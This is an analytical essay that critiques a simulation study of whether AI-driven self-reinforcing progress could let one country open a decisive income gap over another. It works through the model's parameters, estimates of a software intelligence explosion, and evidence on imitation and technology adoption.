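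If two economies start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundred-fold gap in 20 years. If the follower grew by 2 per cent a year, the leader would have to grow by about 28 per cent, which Sytsma notes is slightly below the 30 per cent that economists often use to define explosive growth. Many of his runs reach a hundred-fold gap much sooner. In his companion post, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years for runs with self-reinforcing progress, with some taking only three. From a level start, opening the gap in ten years requires the leader's income relative to the follower's to rise by 58 per cent a year. To open it in three, that ratio must more than quadruple every year.

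The runs that diverge more slowly end with an average income ratio of only 1.3, according to a footnote, so the leader is about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. They still meet the mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage, although many income gaps between countries today are larger.

However, the figure of 1.3 is hard to reconcile with another footnote, where Sytsma says that lowering the threshold to a fifty-fold gap would add about one percentage point (40 runs) to the share of runs that pass it. If 40 of the 1,132 slower runs end at least 50 times apart, and the leader is at least level in the rest, the plain average must be at least 2.7. The two statements would be consistent if 1.3 were the average log gap, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.7. Either way, most of these runs end far below a hundred-fold gap.

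### The sign of λx separates the runs

Sytsma sorts the 2,024 hundred-fold runs by what drives them. In 1,942 of them λx is positive, which means progress is self-reinforcing. The reinvestment loop drives another 80, and the deployment flywheel drives the remaining two.

The first group makes up 96 per cent of the total, but this percentage exaggerates the role of self-reinforcing progress in two ways. First, Sytsma puts a run in this group whenever λx is above zero, even if it is barely above and the other loops have most of the effect. Second, Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 per cent of all runs, whatever their outcome, assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start.

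A more informative figure is how often each kind of draw leads to a hundred-fold gap. Sytsma doesn't publish this, but his counts and his range for λx are enough to estimate it. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx and about 1,500 a negative one. All 844 convergent runs must have a negative λx, because a positive one always makes the gaps grow in his equations.

| Sign of λx | Runs (expected) | Converge | Diverge but stay below 100-fold | Reach 100-fold |
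|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Negative | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5 to 6% |

A run with a positive λx is therefore about 14 times as likely to reach the threshold as a run with a negative one. In the model, if technology gaps shrink when left alone, the other loops can still produce extreme dominance, but they rarely do so within 20 years.

The table also helps to explain why only two runs count as deployment flywheels. Sytsma attributes their rarity to the narrow set of conditions a flywheel needs, and the condition that is rarely met is that hardware stays slack. The flywheel's own inequality, βρ > λx·λz, holds in about 86 per cent of draws with a negative λx and his ranges for the other coefficients. But with an average ρ of 0.5, the leader's deployment gap soon outgrows its hardware gap, and the run then falls under the reinvestment condition. That condition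 holds in slightly less than half of these negative-λx draws, close to the 44 per cent that diverge in Sytsma's results. The near-absence of flywheels therefore depends heavily on his rule for when hardware limits deployment.

The accumulation-driven runs take longer to produce a hundred-fold gap, with a median of about 14.5 years according to Sytsma's companion post. That median includes only runs that reach the gap by year 20, so the typical time for this mechanism is longer.

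### What happens with a different mix of draws

These conditional shares make it possible to recalculate the headline for any belief about how likely self-reinforcing progress is. If p is the share of draws with a positive λx, then

Share reaching a hundred-fold gap = 0.78 × p + 0.055 × (1 − p)

The following shares come from this calculation and are not Sytsma's own, except in the row for 62.5 per cent, which reproduces his totals.

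| Draws with positive λx | Converge | Diverge but stay below 100-fold | Reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 21% | 28% | 51% |
| 50% | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 25% | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| 10% | 51% | 37% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 38% | 5% |

If only a tenth of the draws had a positive λx, with the equations unchanged, about 13 per cent of runs would reach the hundred-fold gap and about half would converge. The 10 per cent is an illustration. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing progress is nearly certain could just as well use 90 per cent, and about 70 per cent of runs would then reach the gap.

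The calculation assumes exactly 2,500 positive draws, although chance could easily move that number by 60 either way, which would change the 78 per cent by about two points. It also keeps Sytsma's equal mix of head starts and capital speeds, his ranges for all the other inputs, and his assumption that those inputs are independent of λx. The independence assumption may well be wrong, because if AI greatly accelerates AI research, developers might also learn unusually quickly from wide use.

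The most important assumption is that positive values of λx are spread evenly up to 0.50. Suppose the leader starts with a log technology gap of 0.25 and no other loop operates. After 20 years, a λx of 0.10 makes its technology 6 times as good as the follower's. With 0.15 the ratio is about 150, and with 0.20 it is about 850,000. With 0.50, the ratio has more than 2,000 digits. No economy could have such a ratio, but the model can produce it because its equations are linear and contain no ceiling. Sytsma's hundred-fold category includes runs like this as well as much milder ones.

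In this example, the gap passes a hundredfold in time only if λx is about 0.15 or higher, and 70 per cent of Sytsma's positive range lies above that value. If positive draws ran only from 0 to 0.10, far fewer than 78 per cent of them would reach the hundredfold threshold. The headline result therefore depends on how strong self-reinforcement can be as well as how often it occurs.

Sytsma's companion post argues that decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions, because 40 to 60 per cent of runs reach the threshold. The runs don't support this claim, because a positive λx is arguably the exceptional assumption, and he built it into most of them. His claim that the hundred-fold gap can arise without a positive λx is better supported, since this happened in 82 runs.

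RAND also has a tradition of using large sets of runs to improve decisions rather than predictions. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes a method for deep uncertainty in which analysts use computation to run a strategy through many plausible futures and find out where it fails. An analyst using this method would learn a good deal from the sharp difference between positive and negative λx, and would not need to count the runs on each side.

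### Where the upper limit comes from

Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in 2025. They put recent progress in AI software at the equivalent of doubling the available computing power every six months, which is a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year. They also estimated that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses a factor of four, so the extra speed is three times the original rate. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after rivals imitate it:

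0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. Earlier studies of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress give some support for the half, but he chose the quarter for simplicity. If only a twentieth of the speed-up remained after imitation, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 0.1. A uniform draw from −0.30 to 0.10 would be positive only a quarter of the time.

The formula also measures the wrong quantity for λx. It gives the amount by which the leader's log technology pulls ahead each year, regardless of the size of the existing gap. In Sytsma's technology equation, a gain of this kind belongs in φ, the head-start term, whereas λx is multiplied by the gap. Over a decade, a steady gain of 0.53 a year adds 5.3 to the log gap, while a λx of 0.50 multiplies the log gap by about 150.

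A steady gain of that size would still make the leader's technology 100 times as good as the follower's in about nine years, if only the leader had automated researchers throughout. But the leader would stop gaining once the follower automated its own research, whereas a positive λx keeps widening the gap by itself. The estimates that Sytsma cites therefore support a large temporary advantage more directly than a compounding one.

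### What the robustness checks cover

On RAND's page for the report, Sytsma describes convergence and divergence as two "robust competitive regimes". Both certainly occur across a wide range of inputs, but his robustness checks provide much less evidence about how often each should occur.

His best-known check applies to his example economies, such as the scaling wall and the intelligence explosion, but not to the 4,000 runs. He reran each example with key coefficients 20 per cent higher or lower, and the type of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 reruns. However, changing a coefficient by 20 per cent can't change its sign. The intelligence-explosion example has a λx of 0.10, so the check covers values from 0.08 to 0.12 but none below zero.

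Statisticians call this a local check. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that local methods examine a model at a single point, while global methods examine many points across the range of inputs. Local results tend to be informative only when the model is linear, since otherwise its behaviour near that point is a poor guide to its behaviour further away. Sytsma's equations are linear in the gaps, but the outcome is not linear in the coefficients, because it switches from convergence to divergence when they cross a threshold.

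*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviews published work and finds that many researchers leave most of the possible combinations of inputs unexamined. The 4,000 runs do better because they vary all the uncertain inputs at once, but they don't test the ranges chosen for those inputs.

Sytsma also tried other thresholds and concludes that the exact cutoff is unimportant, since lowering it from 100-fold to 50-fold barely changes the count. When a log gap in his model grows by 30 per cent a year, the leader goes from 50 times the follower's income to 100 times in about half a year, and reaches 1,000 times less than a year and a half later. Few runs are therefore between two thresholds at year 20, and almost any high threshold would give a similar share. The choice of threshold would matter just as little if the range for λx were badly wrong.

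Sytsma made larger changes to two of the economic inputs. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the share of runs with a decisive economic advantage by less than one percentage point, and using a much wider range for capital depreciation made no material difference. He reports no rerun with a different range for λx, β or ρ, and none with correlated inputs.

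## The assumption that AI speeds up its own progress

Nearly all the hundred-fold income gaps in Sytsma's simulations arise in runs with a positive λx, where a technology lead widens by itself. The top of his range for λx rests on Eth and Davidson's forecast in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI systems did all the research, which is a different question from whether one country would pull away from another.

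### How much rivals copy

Sytsma calculates the upper limit as

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Here θ is the share of the speed-up that he assumes will remain after imitation (one quarter), s is the share of software progress that improves technology in general (one half), m is the speed-up from automated research (fourfold), and 1.4 is the current log growth rate of AI software.

The table changes θ alone and keeps his lower limit of −0.30 and his even spread of draws.

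| θ | Upper limit for λx | Time for the log gap to double at that limit | Draws with a positive λx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 41% |
| 0.25 (Sytsma) | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 62.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 8 months | 78% |

A guess about imitation therefore decides whether self-reinforcing progress drives a minority of the runs or a large majority.

The other inputs are also uncertain. The six-month doubling time behind the 1.4 is Eth and Davidson's compromise between two figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), leaving out improvements made after the main training run. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, not only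 better software.

A more recent figure is lower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a log growth rate of 0.94 a year, which would reduce Sytsma's upper limit to 0.35. They caution that a fuller measure would also count what the models can do in practice.

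The speed-up is the least precise of these estimates. Eth and Davidson argue that a company able to train a frontier model will soon have enough computing power to run millions of copies of it, which could do the work of millions of top researchers. Their "ballpark figure" for the resulting software doubling time is a month or two. They also warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought.

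### When progress feeds on itself

This kind of speed-up could happen once and then fade. Whether it continues depends on another number, r, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They explain it with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of researchers that the same hardware can run. The model starts with one researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, and therefore two months.

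If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last. The pace stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before, which corresponds to an r of 1. Above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which Eth and Davidson expect to happen eventually because there must be some limit to what software can do with fixed hardware.

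Eth and Davidson estimate r from past research by humans. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4, because the estimates miss new capabilities and improvements that multiply one another. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which an explosion driven by software alone would lack.

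This last adjustment moves the range from entirely above the tipping point to both sides of it. Nobody knows how much of past software progress depended on growing hardware. Researchers might get around a shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirty-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a ten-fold gain for a more powerful model. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but aren't confident either way.

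*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from two others, one that works through better chips and one that works through producing more chips. Sytsma's λx corresponds most closely to the software loop, because he models hardware with a separate equation.

### From faster research to a wider gap

Suppose two countries with the same hardware automate AI research, one a month before the other, and neither copies from the other. If the first doubling of software quality takes a month, the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's when the follower starts.

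If r is 0.7, the leader's next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After 300 days its software is 32 times better than at the start, which is very fast progress, but the follower's is 26 times better. The lead has shrunk from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, because the leader is working on harder problems. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The leader reaches the same 32-fold improvement on day 74, when the follower has managed only a three-fold improvement, and the lead is then about ten to one. (The doubling times are Eth and Davidson's, but the comparison of two countries is not.)

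Rapid progress in the whole industry is therefore compatible with a shrinking gap between states. For small gaps, the same reasoning gives a formula for the part of λx that comes from self-improvement:

λx before imitation = (1 − 1/r) × g

where g is the current log growth rate of software. The formula follows from Eth and Davidson's definition of r and isn't in Sytsma's report. The share s drops out, because it scales the gap and the growth of the gap equally.

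If software doubles every two months, g is about 4.2 a year, so an r of 1.4 gives a λx of 1.2 and an r of 0.7 gives −1.8. Sytsma's range for λx, −0.30 to 0.50, corresponds to values of r between only 0.93 and 1.14, while Eth and Davidson's range for r is 0.5 to 2. If research does become this fast, Sytsma's simulations understate how quickly a gap could open or close.

Sytsma's results almost certainly overstate how long the lead could keep widening. Sytsma keeps λx constant for 20 years, but with an r of 3 and a first doubling of one month, the equations reach infinity in less than three months. Real progress would slow well before then as it approached the limits of software, and a follower with similar hardware would approach the same limits a little later. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up, r and the distance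 to those limits as separate parameters. Sytsma's single coefficient can't represent a lead that becomes enormous for a few months and then disappears. Such a lead could still matter if the leader used those months to gain something lasting, such as factories, territory or military superiority.

The formula also assumes that each country learns only from its own research. If the follower can copy most advances, it speeds up when the leader does. Recent AI progress has been fast without opening a wide gap between the best American and Chinese models. In March 2026 the top ratings on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, were 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer about 58 per cent of the time. But these ratings measure what users like, and two models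 with almost equal scores could differ greatly in their usefulness for AI research.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson extends the argument from software to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all work, he argues, a country can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output to invest, so its growth rate rises as its economy gets larger.

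The simplest equation for AI that speeds up its own progress is hyperbolic growth, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k sets the pace of growth. In the following example, both countries are on the same curve and the follower stays exactly two years behind.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 91 | 1.1 |
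| 10 | 10% | 200 | 167 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 25% | 500 | 333 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 19 | 100% | 2,000 | 667 | 3 |
| 19.8 | 500% | 10,000 | 909 | 11 |

The leading country's lead in time never grows, but a two-year lead puts it much further ahead in output when the economy doubles in months than when it doubles in decades. The ratio of its output to its rival's stays modest until growth becomes extremely fast, and Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate.

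Physical production may not allow this, because factories, power stations and robots have to be built, while software can be copied instantly. Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would double in about a year, and he thinks doubling in a few weeks is plausible at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. The RAND growth model in which AI agents add 3.8 percentage points a year is much closer to the economists' view than to his. At that pace, a country would take more than a century to open a hundred-fold gap.

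Trade also changes the argument. If countries trade freely, the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and grow faster. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world GDP before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take America's to about 70 per cent. This works only if the factor of eight applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

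A bloc with half the world's output would still lack some of what it needs. No country can make advanced chips alone, and American firms would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson considers a case in which ending trade reduces every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total and recover quickly if growth were fast enough, so he doesn't think this is a decisive obstacle. His example depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If the leader relied more on foreign suppliers than they relied on it, its share could fall below half and the argument would fail.

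He takes imitation much more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. AGI could strengthen this tendency. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour to foreign manufacturers. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them.

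Imitation can also fail for centuries. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. But that ratio grew by only about 0.7 per cent a year on average, and China's record is a better guide to what a large industrial rival can copy.

Davidson's equation allows a direct comparison of imitation and acceleration. Under hyperbolic growth, a small log gap between two economies grows each year at a rate equal to their current growth rate. If imitation alone would halve the gap in five years, one of Sytsma's illustrative values, the lead shrinks until growth exceeds about 14 per cent a year and widens after that. A country that led at the start of the AGI era could therefore lose most of its advantage before growth was fast enough to increase it. The threshold would be higher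 if AI also made imitation faster.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying the leader to become harder, because once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, no human employee will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. That is a big condition, since rivals who believed the argument would have strong reason to do one or the other. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

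Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. Even then, the lead might not last, because the leader would stop growing at the limits of technology and others would catch up, unless it had already claimed resources they could not reach. His example is solar energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

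### The evidence in 2026

AI companies now use their own systems for much of their programming. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models wrote 80 per cent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A headline in The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result.

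The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how fast research advances. Anthropic reported that human review of Claude's code had become the bottleneck, and described this as a case of Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps only as much as the remaining steps allow. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the project finishes only 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people still set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far, but says energy and chips could cause one.

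Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this feedback, asking whether AI systems could make progress accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their basic model, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce AI that is better at research. Suppose that a 10 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by 3 per cent through the first effect and by another 5 per cent through the second. Improvements then arrive 8 per cent faster on a base that is 10 per cent larger, so the percentage growth rate falls. Acceleration sustains itself only if the two effects add up to more than 10 per cent.

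In this invented example, the total elasticity, which is the combined response to a 1 per cent improvement, is 0.8. The effect on a gap between two countries with equal inputs is the elasticity minus 1, multiplied by the growth rate of software. At the current growth rate of 1.4, self-improvement would contribute −0.28 to λx, so the gap would shrink even without imitation.

For their estimate from real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four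 times at 15 per cent. AI can therefore give researchers large and growing help without making acceleration self-sustaining.

They call this a rough calculation and stress the vast uncertainty in both the data and the model. The 9 per cent figure relies on reported gains, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. They also find ample evidence that the effect has been increasing, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. Several things could hold it back. AI might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, which would keep human labour scarce. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and limits on electricity or capital could slow the growth of that power. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find.

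Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become very good at making AI training more efficient while improving less at the work the rest of the economy needs. Sytsma's s of 0.5 rules out the extreme case, in which almost none of the progress carries over. If AI research accelerated only in the narrow sense, the leader could pull far ahead on AI benchmarks while its income hardly changed relative to the follower's.

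The 2026 estimate therefore gives little support to the claim that λx is already positive, and somewhat more to the claim that it could become positive within a few years. To narrow the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help show whether the industry is accelerating, but not how large θ is, because that depends on how much of each advance a rival country can copy and how soon.

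## How fast capability and use spread

Writers on AI use "diffusion" for two processes. One is spread to rivals, in which a lagging country acquires the leader's AI through imitation, open models, trade or theft. This narrows the technology gap between the two countries. The other is adoption, in which a country's own firms and agencies put AI to use. Adoption determines how much each country gains from the technology it has, so it can narrow or widen the income gap, depending on which country adopts faster.

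In Sytsma's model, when capital adjusts quickly and there is enough hardware, a follower's income per head relative to the leader's equals its relative technology level multiplied by its relative effective labour per head. A follower that copied the leader's AI perfectly but had half as much effective labour per head, because its firms ran few AI agents, would be half as rich as the leader. A follower with technology half as good but twice as much effective labour per head would have the same income as the leader. Comparing each country's best models therefore leaves out differences in how widely AI is deployed.

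### Research knowledge and smartphones as guides

Sytsma bases his estimate of how fast a follower catches up in technology on a figure from studies of research and development. Economists often treat past research as capital that loses value, and they usually assume it loses 15 per cent a year. Sytsma uses this rate as his central estimate for catch-up and allows a rate of up to 30 per cent. These rates correspond to half-lives of 4.6 and 2.3 years.

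The analogy is weak because research loses value for more than one reason. If a rival copies a firm's method, the method is worth less to the firm and the gap between them narrows. But the method also loses value if the firm invents something better, and then the gap may widen. If a leading AI company's new model makes its previous one worthless, obsolescence is very fast, but the company may not have lost any of its lead. The analogy can also make knowledge seem to spread more slowly than it does, because a patent can keep research valuable to its owner for years after every competitor has understood it.

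Sytsma's limit of 30 per cent also rules out very fast imitation. If the limit allowed a half-life of one year (a λx of about −0.70) and draws were still spread evenly up to 0.50, about 42 per cent of runs would have self-reinforcing progress, instead of 62.5 per cent. At the success rates estimated earlier from Sytsma's counts, about a third of all runs would then reach a hundred-fold income gap, instead of half. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, give a reason to consider fast imitation. They note that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba narrowed the performance gap with American companies despite export controls, partly through cheaper training methods and the open release of some models.

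Sytsma bases his estimate of how quickly the deployment gap closes on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10 to 50 per cent in four years. He therefore uses a baseline half-life of four years, and his range for λz, the coefficient for how quickly the gap closes, corresponds to half-lives from 1.9 to 7.7 years. However, the smartphone figure measures how quickly people in one population took up a product, not how quickly a gap between two countries closes.

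The difference matters even if both countries follow the same adoption curve. In the example below, adoption in the leading country rises from 10 to 50 per cent in four years along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the follower is always two years behind.

| Year | Leader's adoption | Follower's adoption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
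| 8 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 96% | 90% | 1.07 |

The log gap shrinks at a rate that would halve it in seven years over the first four years, and in 1.4 years over the last two, so it has no single half-life. It closes quickly at the end only because people in the leading country don't need a second smartphone, so ownership there stops rising while the follower catches up. AI agents may have no such ceiling. A firm that already runs ten agents for each employee could still want a hundred, so the gap between two countries could stay open long after every firm in both had started using AI.

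Sytsma's λz also combines the two processes that are confused when both are called "diffusion": imitation by the follower, and the growth of suppliers and skills that make deployment easier. It covers the saturation of the leader's market as well. A follower's government can influence the first two but not the third.

### When catch-up is too slow

Whether a lead grows can depend on how fast the capability behind it spreads. The stable-gap economy, one of Sytsma's examples, shows where the thresholds lie. The thresholds and the table below are based on his coefficients, but he did not calculate them.

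With binding hardware, this economy meets the reinvestment condition, and the lead grows, whenever λx is above −0.10, which means imitation would take more than 6.9 years to halve the technology gap. With slack hardware, the flywheel condition applies instead, and the follower can prevent divergence only if λx is below −0.53, which means halving the gap in less than 1.3 years, a rate well outside the range that Sytsma sampled. He gives the economy a half-life of 4.6 years, between the two thresholds, so the lead grows only if hardware is slack.

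In the next table, only the speed of technological catch-up varies. The leader again has a six-month head start, and capital adjusts fast.

| Half-life of the technology gap | λx | Income ratio after 20 years, hardware slack | Income ratio after 20 years, hardware binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.69 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 years | −0.30 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 years | −0.15 | 1,500 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | −0.07 | Over a million | 2.2 |
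| No catch-up | 0 | Over a million | 6 |

When hardware is the binding constraint, the outcome does not change sharply at the 6.9-year threshold. If the follower's catch-up half-life is 10 years, which is past the threshold, the leader is only 2.2 times as rich after two decades. Even if the follower never copies anything, the ratio is about 6. When hardware is slack, the follower falls far behind at any catch-up speed that Sytsma allows. The figures above a million are artefacts of his linear equations, but they do show that ordinary imitation does little to stop the follower falling behind when use and learning strongly reinforce each other.

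The threshold for binding hardware also depends on β, the strength of learning by doing. Halving β to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 14 years, and doubling it to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 3.5 years. With β, μ and λh at the middle of the ranges in Sytsma's main simulations, the threshold is 4.9 years, very close to the 4.6 years implied by his central estimate. The gap shrinks if the follower closes 15 per cent of it a year and grows if the follower closes 14 per cent. Either change would be too slow to show up in economic data for decades.

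Uncertainty about the smartphone calibration of λz matters far less than uncertainty about the research calibration of λx. λz is the rate at which the deployment gap would close by itself, and it affects whether the two economies diverge only while hardware is slack. When hardware binds, as it soon does in most of Sytsma's runs, λz drops out of the condition for divergence.

### Why a lag in months is not a half-life

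People who follow the AI race often describe the follower's position as a lag. For example, its best model might match what the leader's best model could do six months earlier. This lag measures how far behind the follower is, not how quickly it is catching up. Readers can easily mistake it for a half-life of six months, which would mean that the technology gap halves every six months and nearly disappears within a few years.

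A follower can stay a short time behind the leader without ever narrowing the gap in capability. Suppose that AI software improves at a log rate of 1.4 a year, the figure Sytsma uses, and that the follower is always six months behind. The log gap then stays at 0.7, so the leader's software remains about twice as good as the follower's and the gap never halves. If progress sped up, the gap would grow even at a constant lag, as it does between the two economies on the same hyperbolic curve.

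A constant lag doesn't show that imitation is weak either. In Sytsma's technology equation, the gap holds steady when the leader's new gains replace what imitation removes. Suppose again that the log gap is steady at 0.7. If the leader's own research pulls it ahead by 0.5 a year, imitation must remove 0.5 a year, which implies a λx of −0.71 and a half-life of about one year. If the leader pulls ahead by only 0.1 a year, the same gap implies a λx of −0.14 and a half-life of about five years. An observed lag of six months is compatible with both half-lives, but in the stable-gap economy with slack hardware, the lead shrinks with the first and explodes with the second.

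Researchers could tell these cases apart by observing what happens to the gap when the leader stops improving. If a leading company paused its training runs for a year and the follower closed half the gap in that time, this would be good evidence for a half-life of about a year. Without a pause, researchers could compare how the gap changed during periods of fast and slow progress by the leader. A single comparison of two models isn't enough. The best American and Chinese chatbots had nearly equal user ratings in March 2026, which shows that the gap was small on that measure, but not whether it was closing.

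Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fit the idea of a half-life especially badly. When a developer in the leading country publishes such a model, the follower gets all of its capability the same day. The technology gap falls at once, rather than gradually, to whatever lead the leader's unpublished models have over the published one, then grows until the next release. The average gap depends on how often developers publish and how much they hold back, and a government or a company can change either with one decision. A constant λx estimated from years of open publication would therefore be a poor predictor of the gap after publication stops.

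Adoption is similarly hard to measure. Surveys usually record only whether a firm uses AI at all. Two countries could each have 20 per cent of firms using AI, while one has an AI agent for every ten people and the other has one for every person. If each agent does the work of one human worker, the second country has about 1.8 times as much effective labour per head, but the survey results would be the same. Sytsma's deployment gap depends on the amount of AI work, so such surveys could miss most of it.

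### Earlier technologies arrived sooner but use diverged

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. They studied 25 major technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, in up to 139 countries. They found that a technology's growth curve has a similar shape in different countries, but is shifted to the right in some and down in others. They used the rightward shift to estimate the adoption lag, which is how far a country trails the world frontier in the version of the technology it uses. They used the downward shift to estimate the intensity of use, after allowing for the size of each country's economy.

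The average adoption lag was 42 years, but the lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. It fell faster outside the West, so the difference in lag between rich and poor countries shrank. According to Comin (2016), mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within very few years of each other.

Intensity of use moved in the other direction. The following figures come from putting two dates of invention into Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends.

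| Fitted trend | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a growth model. Average income per head in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. With both trends included, the model reproduces about 75 per cent of the increase in this ratio. Differences in adoption lags matter most in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

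If AI followed this pattern, poorer countries would get it almost immediately and still fall behind, because they would use much less of it. A short lag between the best models of two countries would then be a poor guide to their relative power. But the trend in intensity explains only about 11 per cent of the variation among non-Western countries, compared with 41 per cent for the trend in lags. Intensity also hasn't fallen steadily from one invention to the next. Across all countries, the average intensity of use relative to the West was about 27 per cent for cars, invented in 1885, and about 47 per cent for the internet. Recent digital technologies had smaller gaps in use than late nineteenth-century machines, so extending the trend to AI would be risky.

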